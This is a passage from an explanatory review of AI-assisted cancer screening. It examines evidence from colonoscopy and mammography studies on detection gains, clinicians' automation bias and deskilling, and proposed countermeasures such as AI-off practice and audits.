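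No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe prevents colorectal cancer. The earlier finding that each point of ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer implies that a gain of 4.9 points would lower the risk by about 14%. This estimate is optimistic because doctors with a high ADR probably also do other parts of the examination better, while the extra adenomas found with CADe are mostly small.

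Even if the estimate were right, the benefit would be hard to observe. In the study that established the link, patients had between 4.8 and 9.8 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, depending on their doctor's ADR. A 14% reduction would be about one fewer cancer per 10,000 person-years. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 100,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to detect that difference reliably.

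GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a far larger effect in an American analysis, with interval cancer occurring at nearly half the rate seen in earlier practice. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes the analysis as a comparison of two periods, 2015 to 2019 and 2022 to 2025, with more than 1.5 million matched patients in each. Any other improvements between those periods would also make AI look more effective.

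The size of the reduction is a reason for doubt. If each one-point rise in ADR lowers the risk by 3%, halving the risk would take a rise of about 23 points, several times what CADe achieves in trials. Mansour estimated in early 2025 that fewer than half of endoscopy centres used AI. If a similar share of the later patients had AI-assisted examinations, the software would have had to prevent nearly every interval cancer among them to halve the overall rate. Recent patients have also had less time to develop a cancer, which would lower the later rate unless the researchers used the same follow-up period for both eras.

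Experts have to rely on models until cancers can be counted in trials. Lux and colleagues cite a simulation by Halvorsen and colleagues as the basis for recommendations that range from weak support for CADe to advice against it. Calafiore reports that a large cluster-randomised trial now under way in Europe should show whether CADe reduces the number of people who develop or die of colorectal cancer.

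## Computer aids in breast screening: routine records and randomised trials

Radiologists had computer aids for mammograms long before endoscopists had CADe, so breast screening has longer records of routine use. American registries link those records to the cancers that readers missed, but the records mostly cover the older CAD software. Studies of current AI in screening programmes are recent and compare whole workflows, in which the software may also determine how many radiologists read an examination.

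### CAD in American registries

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008, they used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*.

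Three studies used registries of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium to measure the effect of computer-aided detection in ordinary practice. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first two, which used film mammograms. His 2007 study covered 222,135 women, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) covered 684,956 women, according to MDedge. Lehman and colleagues then examined digital mammograms from 323,973 women.

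The table's figures for Fenton's two studies compare the same facilities before and after they adopted CAD. The figures for the third study compare examinations read without and with CAD. NEJM Clinician reports the rates from the 2011 study.

| | Fenton, 2007 | Fenton and colleagues, 2011 | Lehman and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1998–2002 | 1998–2006 | 2003–2009 |
| Mammograms | 429,345 | 1.6 million | 625,625 |
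| Facilities | 43, of which 7 adopted CAD | 90, of which 25 used CAD | 66 |
| Sensitivity without and with CAD | 80.4% and 84.0% | No change | 87.3% and 85.3% |
| Specificity without and with CAD | 90.2% and 87.2% | 91.9% and 91.4% | 91.4% and 91.6% |
| Recall rate without and with CAD | 10.1% and 13.2% | 8.4% and 8.9% | 9.1% and 8.7% |

In the 2007 study, radiologists recalled many more women once they had CAD. The gain in sensitivity could be due to chance, since only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with the software. NIH reports that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer that CAD marked. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 were recalled needlessly and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. These records suggest that commission errors were common when the software was new.

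The rise in recalls was much smaller in the 2011 study, and the 2015 study found no rise. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss most of the software's marks, which would spare healthy women unnecessary recalls but also remove most of the software's benefit. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including the years, the facilities and the change from film to digital images.

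According to Diagnostic Imaging, another explanation from the 2011 study is that CAD may have done better in clinical trials because radiologists in ordinary practice follow the rules for its use less strictly. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram without CAD first, and not to drop a planned recall because CAD had not marked the finding. If they did drop such recalls, using CAD could lower sensitivity even though it only adds marks.

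In a favourable analysis described in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Gromet found that a single reader became more sensitive with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. However, Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies that found more recalls and no significant gain in detection.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial that recruited 31,057 women to test whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it, a practical question for programmes short of radiologists. But the trial did not compare one reader with CAD and one without, so it can't show whether CAD made an individual reader less vigilant.

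### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Comparing radiologists who use CAD with those who don't can be misleading if the two groups differ in skill. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. These radiologists detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

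Over-reliance on CAD could produce this result if radiologists search less carefully or trust CAD too much when it leaves an area unmarked. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

The types of cancer detected also loosely fit this explanation. Across the whole study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without it. DCIS is an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, and it often shows up as specks of calcium. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was slightly lower with CAD (82.1% against 85.0%), but this difference could be due to chance.

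The result for the 107 radiologists is based on few cancers. They read 337,572 examinations with CAD and 45,990 without it. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 230 of the women whose examinations were read without CAD had cancer, and the radiologists missed roughly 24 of them. If they had missed about 15 more, their sensitivity would have been the same with and without CAD. The upper end of the confidence interval is also close to 1, the value that would mean no difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

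The same radiologist may also see different women with and without CAD. Lehman and colleagues explain that these radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without it, and differences between the sites could affect how easy the cancers were to find. For example, radiologists in Fenton's 2007 data caught 77% of cancers in women last screened 9 to 15 months earlier, and 88% after a gap of 21 to 27 months. A cancer that has had longer to grow is easier to see. In the 2015 study, 73% of examinations with CAD came about a year after the previous one, compared with 58% of those without. That difference alone could lower sensitivity with CAD by nearly two percentage points.

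The researchers adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, but they could not adjust for every difference between sites. For the 107 radiologists, they adjusted only for that interval and the women's age and race or ethnicity. Breast density, which affects how well cancers show up, was missing for 40% of all examinations without CAD and 14% of those with CAD. The researchers also note that radiologists may have preferred to use CAD on difficult mammograms.

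A stricter threshold for recall is another possible cause. The 107 radiologists correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy women with CAD and 89.6% without it. But a stricter threshold is unlikely to explain all the evidence, because accuracy was still lower with CAD in an analysis of 135 radiologists that allowed for different thresholds.

To tell over-reliance from these alternatives, researchers would need to know which missed cancers CAD had marked. If over-reliance was the cause, radiologists using CAD should have missed more of the unmarked cancers than they did without it, but no more of the marked ones. Lehman and colleagues report no such breakdown. Their study is good evidence that CAD did not help in American practice, but weaker evidence that it made radiologists miss cancers.

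### Two large studies of current AI

Current AI is more accurate than CAD was, and European programmes have tested it on a large scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study at 12 German screening sites. Both studies compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading.

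| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Who received AI-supported reading | Women whom the researchers assigned to it at random | Women whose images at least one radiologist chose to read with it |
| Radiologists per examination with AI | One, or two if the AI rated the risk as high | Two, of whom one or both used the AI |
| When the radiologist saw the AI's output | Marks after a first look without them | A "normal" tag before reading; alerts only after a negative reading |
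| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Recall rate with and without AI | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.7% and 3.8% (adjusted) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not yet reported |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Not directly measured |

The MASAI detection and workload figures come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

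### MASAI

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the workflow. Transpara, a tool Gommers also used in her eye-tracking experiment, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them, if there were any.

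This order resembles second-reader mode and should limit how much the marks bias the first look. The AI can still have some influence, because a radiologist who knows that an examination was assigned to single reading also knows that the AI did not give it the highest score.

The rate of interval cancers, the main outcome, was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that the AI-supported workflow was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In women screened with AI, fewer interval cancers were larger than 2 cm or had spread locally beyond the breast (38 versus 48), and fewer were of types other than luminal A, which usually grows slowly (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

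Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a larger gain in sensitivity, from 60% to 71.1%, in women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see.

The rise in sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

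Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screen. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. Conti and colleagues raise this concern because the interim analysis found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without, a difference that accounted for 22 of the 41 additional cancers found by then. The expert panel is more reassuring, describing most of the additional cancers in the later analysis as small, invasive and without spread to the lymph nodes.

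MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't show how the AI's output affected any one radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group had AI marks and a sorted workload, but most examinations had one reader instead of two. A radiologist might rely on the AI too much and still do better with it than two colleagues do without it. In the trial, the AI workflow found more cancers without increasing interval cancers beyond the agreed margin.

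### PRAIM

German screening, like Swedish screening, uses double reading, followed by a consensus conference where needed. The researchers made Vara MG, an AI system with its own image viewer, available to 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The team included people from Vara, which makes the system.

Vara MG tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the images. It also selected about 1.5% of examinations as highly suspicious. Radiologists read these without any marks, and an alert appeared only if they judged the images unsuspicious. The alert, which Vara calls a "safety net", showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

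Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the Vara viewer. Some used Vara to read the examinations that the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for comparing the four images. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist submitted the report with Vara, so this habit put more of the suspicious examinations into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call the resulting bias severe and changed their planned analysis because of it.

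The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. The researchers then adjusted for the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag, giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to have been read with or without AI. The adjusted difference was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%), so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment.

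The adjustment is in the right direction. A simple calculation from the published counts, giving both groups the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations, yields about 6.9 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.6 without. But this does not correct for other reasons to switch viewers. For instance, a radiologist might open an examination tagged normal, notice something odd and finish the report with the other software. That would put more cancers in the control group and make the AI look less useful than it was.

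The benefit may be smaller than the detection rate suggests. DCIS, which may never become invasive, accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Radiologists also found fewer high-grade invasive cancers with AI (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). Missing these cancers would be serious because they tend to grow quickly, but the difference was barely significant and was one of many comparisons, and in MASAI there were fewer aggressive interval cancers with AI. The interval cancers in Germany should show whether radiologists missed more high-grade tumours with AI, and Eisemann and colleagues expect those results after two to three years of follow-up.

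The study did not measure how much work the AI saved overall. With the AI viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. It is unclear whether the tag made radiologists read faster, because simpler images take less time anyway and the researchers could not time readings in the control group.

### AI that the radiologist cannot see

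MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with reported results when its interval-cancer findings appeared, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Other prospective studies used different arrangements, some of which prevent the AI from influencing the first reading.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI read the images independently and the radiologists did not know its results. An examination with a high enough AI score went to the consensus discussion even if both radiologists had found it normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

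The AI could therefore be useful without influencing anyone's first reading. Automation bias could arise only in the consensus discussion. The gain in detection was smaller than in MASAI or PRAIM, but the studies used different software, thresholds and comparison groups, so the difference does not show that seeing the AI's output helps readers.

Eisemann and colleagues also cite a study by Ng and colleagues in which AI acted as an additional reader and referred suspicious examinations to another radiologist. More cancers were detected, most of them aggressive. The expert panel cites a non-randomised study of AI-supported screening in which detection rose by 17%, reading workload fell by 34% and false positives fell by 32%. Several workflows seem to improve results, whether or not the radiologist sees the AI's opinion while reading.

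### Cancers that the AI rates as low risk

A better overall result can hide cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI. Suppose over-reliance led radiologists to miss 15 of the roughly 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group. Without those misses, sensitivity would have been 84% instead of 80.5%. Even with them, the trial would have reported an improvement over the control group's 73.8%, and the misses would not have been visible in its headline results. A different way of displaying the AI's output might have prevented them.

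AI tools give some cancers a low score. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later had an interval cancer. It gave the mammograms of 143 women, or one in three, the highest score of 10, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. In a workflow like MASAI's, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of the other 286.

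A second radiologist would not necessarily have found those 286 cancers. The original readers had already missed every cancer in the sample, and many interval cancers leave no visible trace at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%), even though they were looking back at cases that had turned out to be cancer. The women most at risk from over-reliance are those with a visible cancer that the AI scores low, and these two samples do not show how many such women a screening programme includes.

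The Swedish sample also suggests how much AI could help. Of the 143 examinations with the highest score, 10, 96 showed at least minimal signs of cancer, and the AI had correctly located the cancer in 83 of those. If radiologists had acted on all 83, interval cancers would have fallen by 19%. But a score of 10 is far too common for radiologists to recall every woman who receives it. If the AI were limited to flagging 1% of women, the reduction would be under 5%. The 12% reduction in MASAI is between these two estimates, though it may be due to chance.

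PRAIM gives more direct evidence on cancers the AI had rated as unlikely, because the system calculated its predictions for women in both groups. The table shows the outcomes of examinations that the AI rated as normal.

| Examinations the AI rated as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
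| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

If radiologists had found cancers in the AI group at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. The tag would produce such a gap if it made them less likely to notice a cancer. By a simple calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in 15. The gap could also have arisen if radiologists switched viewers when they found something suspicious.

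In the other rows, radiologists in the AI group sent slightly more of these women to a consensus conference and recalled slightly more of them, which seems to count against over-reliance. But they recalled more women in general. Among examinations that the AI did not rate as normal, the recall rate was 9.2% in the AI group and 7.0% in the control group. The tag may therefore have kept recalls lower than they would otherwise have been. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that labelling examinations as normal may "exploit automation bias" to avoid needless recalls.

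Avoiding those recalls means missing any cancers among the women. In the AI group, radiologists recalled about 95 women with a normal tag for each cancer they found among them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the adjusted recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and cancer detection would still have been almost 17% higher.

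That calculation counts only cancers found at screening. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed appears later, as an interval cancer or at the next screen. Once the German follow-up is complete, researchers could compare how often radiologists missed cancers that the AI had rated as normal, with and without the AI viewer. This would test for omission errors better than comparing total detection, although the radiologists' choice of viewer would still complicate the comparison. MASAI could provide a cleaner comparison if the researchers ran the AI on the control group's stored images and matched the interval cancers by risk score.

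### Correct alerts that radiologists dismissed

In PRAIM, the AI's safety-net alert appeared in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had first judged unsuspicious. Radiologists rejected the alert in 1,156 of these, just over half, and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

If radiologists had accepted every alert, they would have sent twice as many of these women to a consensus conference, so they were not deferring automatically. They recalled only about half of the women whose alerts they accepted. More than one in three of those recalled had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in the AI group.

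Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be too strong, because two radiologists read each examination. If the second had already found the images suspicious, the case would have gone to consensus without the alert. Even so, 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000, close to the adjusted gain of one per 1,000, so the alerts probably account for much of the AI's benefit.

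Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a cancer. If 5% did, radiologists dismissed about 58 correct warnings. The true share is probably below the 19% among accepted alerts, because radiologists looked again at the images and found them unconvincing. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these women in their follow-up and say the rejections may have been either sensible protection against needless recalls or missed chances to find cancer early.

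They also argue that showing the alert only after a negative reading limits automation bias, and it does stop the marks from anchoring the first judgement. But a radiologist who knows that an alert will follow may search less carefully beforehand, as Du-Crow's untrained observers did with CAD. An examination without an alert could then seem safer than it is. PRAIM did not record how radiologists searched, so its data can't be used to check whether this happened.

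### Radiologists' performance without the tool

None of these studies was designed to measure deskilling, and Sánchez found no direct evidence on it from mammography in his search.

Lehman's study provides a little indirect evidence about whether the older software eroded radiologists' skills. The 107 radiologists who used CAD at some sites but not others detected 89.6% of cancers when reading without it. Radiologists who never used CAD seem to have detected about 86%, judging from the totals for all unaided examinations. If using CAD had badly damaged the first group's skills, we would expect them to do worse than colleagues who never used it. However, the two groups may have differed in ability from the start, and the first group also recalled more healthy women. The first group detected only 83.3% of cancers when reading with CAD, which suggests over-reliance, if anything, rather than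 lost skill.

The German control group might provide better evidence about current AI. Most radiologists contributed examinations to both groups, so they read some women's examinations without the AI viewer in the same months that they used it for others. Researchers could check whether the radiologists' unaided detection fell as they gained experience with the AI. However, the radiologists often chose the viewer according to the tag, which would make any trend hard to interpret, and there is no published baseline from before July 2021.

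Deskilling is also much harder to detect in mammography than in colonoscopy, because cancer is so rare. The Polish team detected a drop of about a fifth in ADR with fewer than 1,500 unaided colonoscopies. To detect the same relative fall in mammography sensitivity, from 75% to 60%, researchers would need about 150 women with cancer before AI was introduced and as many afterwards. At the cancer rate in MASAI's control group, that means about 22,000 screening examinations in each period, followed by a wait of up to two years for interval cancers to appear.

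A radiologist could lose a noticeable amount of skill before routine records revealed it, because each radiologist reads few cancers. Radiologists in PRAIM averaged about 7,800 readings each over 20 months, of which roughly 48 were of women whose cancer the programme found. Prepared sets with many cancers would reveal a loss sooner, but the Stockholm readers recalled far more women in such a set than radiologists had in routine screening, so a good score there would not guarantee the same vigilance in the clinic.

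## Countermeasures, professional guidance and law

Researchers have tested several measures against automation bias, mostly in short experiments with planted errors. Measures against deskilling, such as regular work without AI, are still based largely on expert advice.

### Explaining the AI's suggestions

Clinicians might catch more of a tool's errors if it explained its suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested this online with 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist gave a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammography cases, for 30 ratings in all. They believed a real AI was advising them, but the researchers had written the suggestions and made eight of the 30 wrong. Six were off by one category and two were off by two categories.

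In one experiment, the first group saw only the AI's suggestions, the second could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and the third could open both the heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. In the other experiment, all four groups had all the explanations, but three of them first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

Overall, the radiologists chose the right category in 78% of ratings when the suggestion was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

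Radiologists looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it could hardly have helped. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, so its failure is stronger evidence against it. The experiments could still have missed a moderate benefit. If the seven groups were of equal size, each made only about 105 ratings with wrong advice. By a simple calculation, the rates at which two such groups resisted that advice could differ by up to 12 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

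Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite this study as showing that wrong advice led radiologists to miss 16% of cancers. The figure appears to be the share of all 2,760 ratings that were too low, whether the advice was right or wrong. The study compared BI-RADS categories and did not count missed cancers.

A measure that only makes readers more sceptical could do harm. When the radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, their own rating was wrong 70% of the time. Overall, 64% of their ratings were correct, but 73% would have been correct if they had accepted every suggestion. They needed a better way to tell which suggestions to reject.

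Giving readers more time may help. The radiologists were more accurate on cases where they spent longer than average. When they consulted a wrong suggestion but still chose the right category, they took a mean of 89 seconds, compared with 79 seconds overall. But slower readers may have been more careful or more skilled, so giving everyone ten more seconds might not have the same effect.

### Warning people that the tool can fail

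Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings on people with no medical training. In each of three experiments, 40 participants learned to recognise a few masses and then searched for them in mammograms. When a mass was present, a red box marked it in 60% of cases, marked the wrong place in 20% and did not appear in the other 20%. A box also appeared on a quarter of the images without a mass.

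In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and half read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made about the same number of errors. The second experiment used much stronger instructions. One group was told to use the boxes because they accurately predicted where cancers were, and the other was told to ignore them because they were often wrong. When a box marked the wrong place, the group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though both differences were barely significant.

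In those two experiments, half the images contained a mass. In the third, only 10% did, and the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Cancer is even rarer in screening, so the third result is more relevant.

Kunar and Watson's results support a weaker conclusion than their claim that simple, inexpensive instructions can dramatically improve reading with CAD. They compared a strong warning with strong encouragement and had no group with neutral instructions, so the encouragement may have caused some of the difference by making people rely more on the CAD boxes. In the second experiment, the warning also made no detectable difference to omission errors, in which people miss a cancer that has no box at all.

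The warning seemed to have few drawbacks. In the second experiment, the warned group did not miss significantly more of the correctly boxed cancers and responded about as fast as the other group (1.6 seconds on average, against 1.7). But telling clinicians to ignore the tool makes little sense in a clinic that bought it to help them. A practical warning would have to specify which lesions the tool tends to miss, and these experiments did not test such a warning.

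In their reply to letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite this work to support the psychological techniques they mention. It tested brief instructions given to untrained people, so it offers little evidence about clinicians who have used AI for months.

### Judging first and seeing the AI afterwards

The best-known safeguard is for clinicians to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. But in the Milan experiment, radiologists gave in to altered advice about as often when they saw it after deciding as when they saw it before.

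Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found a clearer benefit among 20 untrained participants. They searched 1,000 mammograms with the boxes visible from the start and another 1,000 with the boxes hidden until they answered. One in ten images contained a cancer. Participants missed 21% of cancers when they answered first and 29% when they saw the boxes immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms.

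The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was correct, participants who had answered first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who had not. Presumably, some had said there was no cancer and stuck to that answer despite the correct box.

Whether answering first is a worthwhile safeguard depends on the tool's accuracy. The boxes in this experiment were right for only 60% of cancers. With a tool that was right for 90%, answering first would make people miss more cancers overall, assuming the tool failed in the same ways and people missed the same share of cancers with each kind of box. The extra misses on correctly boxed cancers would outweigh the benefit on the others. But people might rely more on a better tool, which would make answering first more useful.

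Answering first also takes time. Participants took an average of 1.25 seconds to give their first answer and another half a second to give the second. Letting people choose whether to consult the tool saves some of that time, but they lose some of the tool's help. In a separate experiment, participants given this choice looked at the tool's boxes in only 34% of cases. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes always appeared from the start, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

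*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography study in which participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained almost as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). At these rates, feedback improves students' accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. Although students became more accurate overall, their accuracy fell by 3.4 points in examinations that showed disease, where a mistake could delay treatment.

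Asking for an answer first has another use, because it makes reliance measurable. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with AI. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate:

**Reliance = change from first to final estimate ÷ (that change + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)**

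If someone first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, they have moved 15 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so their reliance is 0.75. The measure does not show whether they were right to move.

The researchers therefore also measured how often wrong advice turned a correct first estimate into a wrong one, as a share of all AI-assisted estimates. That share depends heavily on how often the AI errs. If the AI were wrong on two of the 20 slides, someone who adopted both errors would still have a rate of at most 10%. A hospital that used this measure should also report the share among only the cases with wrong advice.

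A later analysis of the same data, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, and that more experienced participants relied on it less. A first judgement may therefore protect least in a busy clinic, where people would also be most tempted to rush it.

### Displaying uncertainty and changing the alert threshold

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend interfaces that show how uncertain the AI is and what its cues are based on. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) also recommends showing confidence levels, and says clinicians should explicitly confirm the AI's recommendations before they enter the medical record. These measures are proposals rather than trial findings.

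Displaying a tool's uncertainty helps only if that uncertainty tends to be high when the tool is wrong. A tool that misses a cancer may report a low score with high confidence. In the English eye-tracking experiment, the software showed scores as well as marks, yet the radiologists' sensitivity still fell steeply on the cancers the software missed. This is only indirect evidence that displaying uncertainty would not help, because the scores measured suspicion rather than uncertainty.

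Explicit confirmation takes time. A radiologist could fairly easily confirm one rating per examination, but an endoscopist could hardly confirm every box, since some studies have counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy. Dismissing them at five seconds each would add more than two minutes.

Hospitals could also ask for a lower alert threshold, so that the tool misses fewer lesions. In the earlier hypothetical screening programme, the tool missed six of 60 cancers and marked 994 healthy women. If a lower threshold halves the misses but doubles the false alarms, the tool marks three more cancers and another 994 healthy women. The share of marked women who have cancer falls from about 5% to under 3%.

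Readers who see so many false marks may learn to dismiss correct ones too. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks. A higher threshold would remove many false marks but leave more cancers unmarked. It might also make readers more reluctant to recall women, as seems to have happened in Stockholm. That experiment used only one threshold, so it could not show how readers would have behaved with another.

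### Practice without the AI

Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "AI-off practice" for periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled. They want clinicians to maintain their ability to find disease without AI and to judge the AI's output. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence and specific teaching on serrated lesions.

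Practice without AI is a reasonable remedy if skill fades through disuse, but existing studies do not show that AI-off days are enough. The endoscopists in Poland and Yokohama all alternated between work with and without AI, yet unaided detection fell in Poland. Neither study compared endoscopists who had regular AI-off days with others who used AI all the time, so neither tested whether such days preserve skill. If endoscopists instead make less effort when the software is off, more days without it might not help unless they also get feedback on what they miss.

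Endoscopists who work without AI on real patients to maintain their skills will miss some adenomas they would have found with it. Suppose an endoscopist performs 500 colonoscopies a year, 100 of them without AI. If AI raises ADR by 4.9 percentage points, as in the Veterans study, about five patients a year who would have had an adenoma found with AI will have none found. Most of those adenomas would probably be small. Practising on recorded videos would avoid these misses, but it would not exercise the skill of exposing the bowel lining.

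In mammography, radiologists can practise on old images without affecting anyone's care. A programme with double reading could also have one of the two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and rotate that role. This would preserve unaided practice and an independent opinion, but sacrifice much of the reduction in workload that makes AI attractive.

### What an audit could detect

Van de Sande and colleagues also advise hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. A combined rate can hide a decline in unaided performance. For example, an endoscopist who finds adenomas in 37% of patients with AI meets the American target of 35%, even if their unaided rate has dropped to 31%.

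Showing a decline also requires unaided results from before AI was introduced. A hospital that already uses AI for everyone has no recent baseline. It can start recording unaided results now, but it can't reconstruct earlier ones.

The table gives the approximate number of unaided colonoscopies needed in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ADR at a 5% significance level.

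| Fall in unaided ADR | Colonoscopies needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 35% to 30% | 1,380 |
| From 35% to 28% | 690 |
| From 35% to 25% | 330 |
| From 35% to 20% | 140 |

The fall from 35% to 28% is about as large, in relative terms, as the one in Poland. An endoscopist who performs 100 unaided colonoscopies a year would need almost seven years in each period to detect it, while ten such endoscopists together would need about eight months. An audit can therefore reveal a decline in a department's average much sooner than in one doctor's work. The actual times would be somewhat longer, because endoscopists differ in how they change and patients differ in how likely they are to have adenomas.

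The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* praises the Japanese study's cumulative-sum method as a way to monitor skill in real time and describes it as independent of sample size. The method can reveal a decline before a fixed audit period ends, but its results are still subject to chance. An endoscopist whose ADR falls from 35% to 28% will find adenomas in about seven fewer of the next 100 patients. Even with no change in skill, chance would often shift the count by five.

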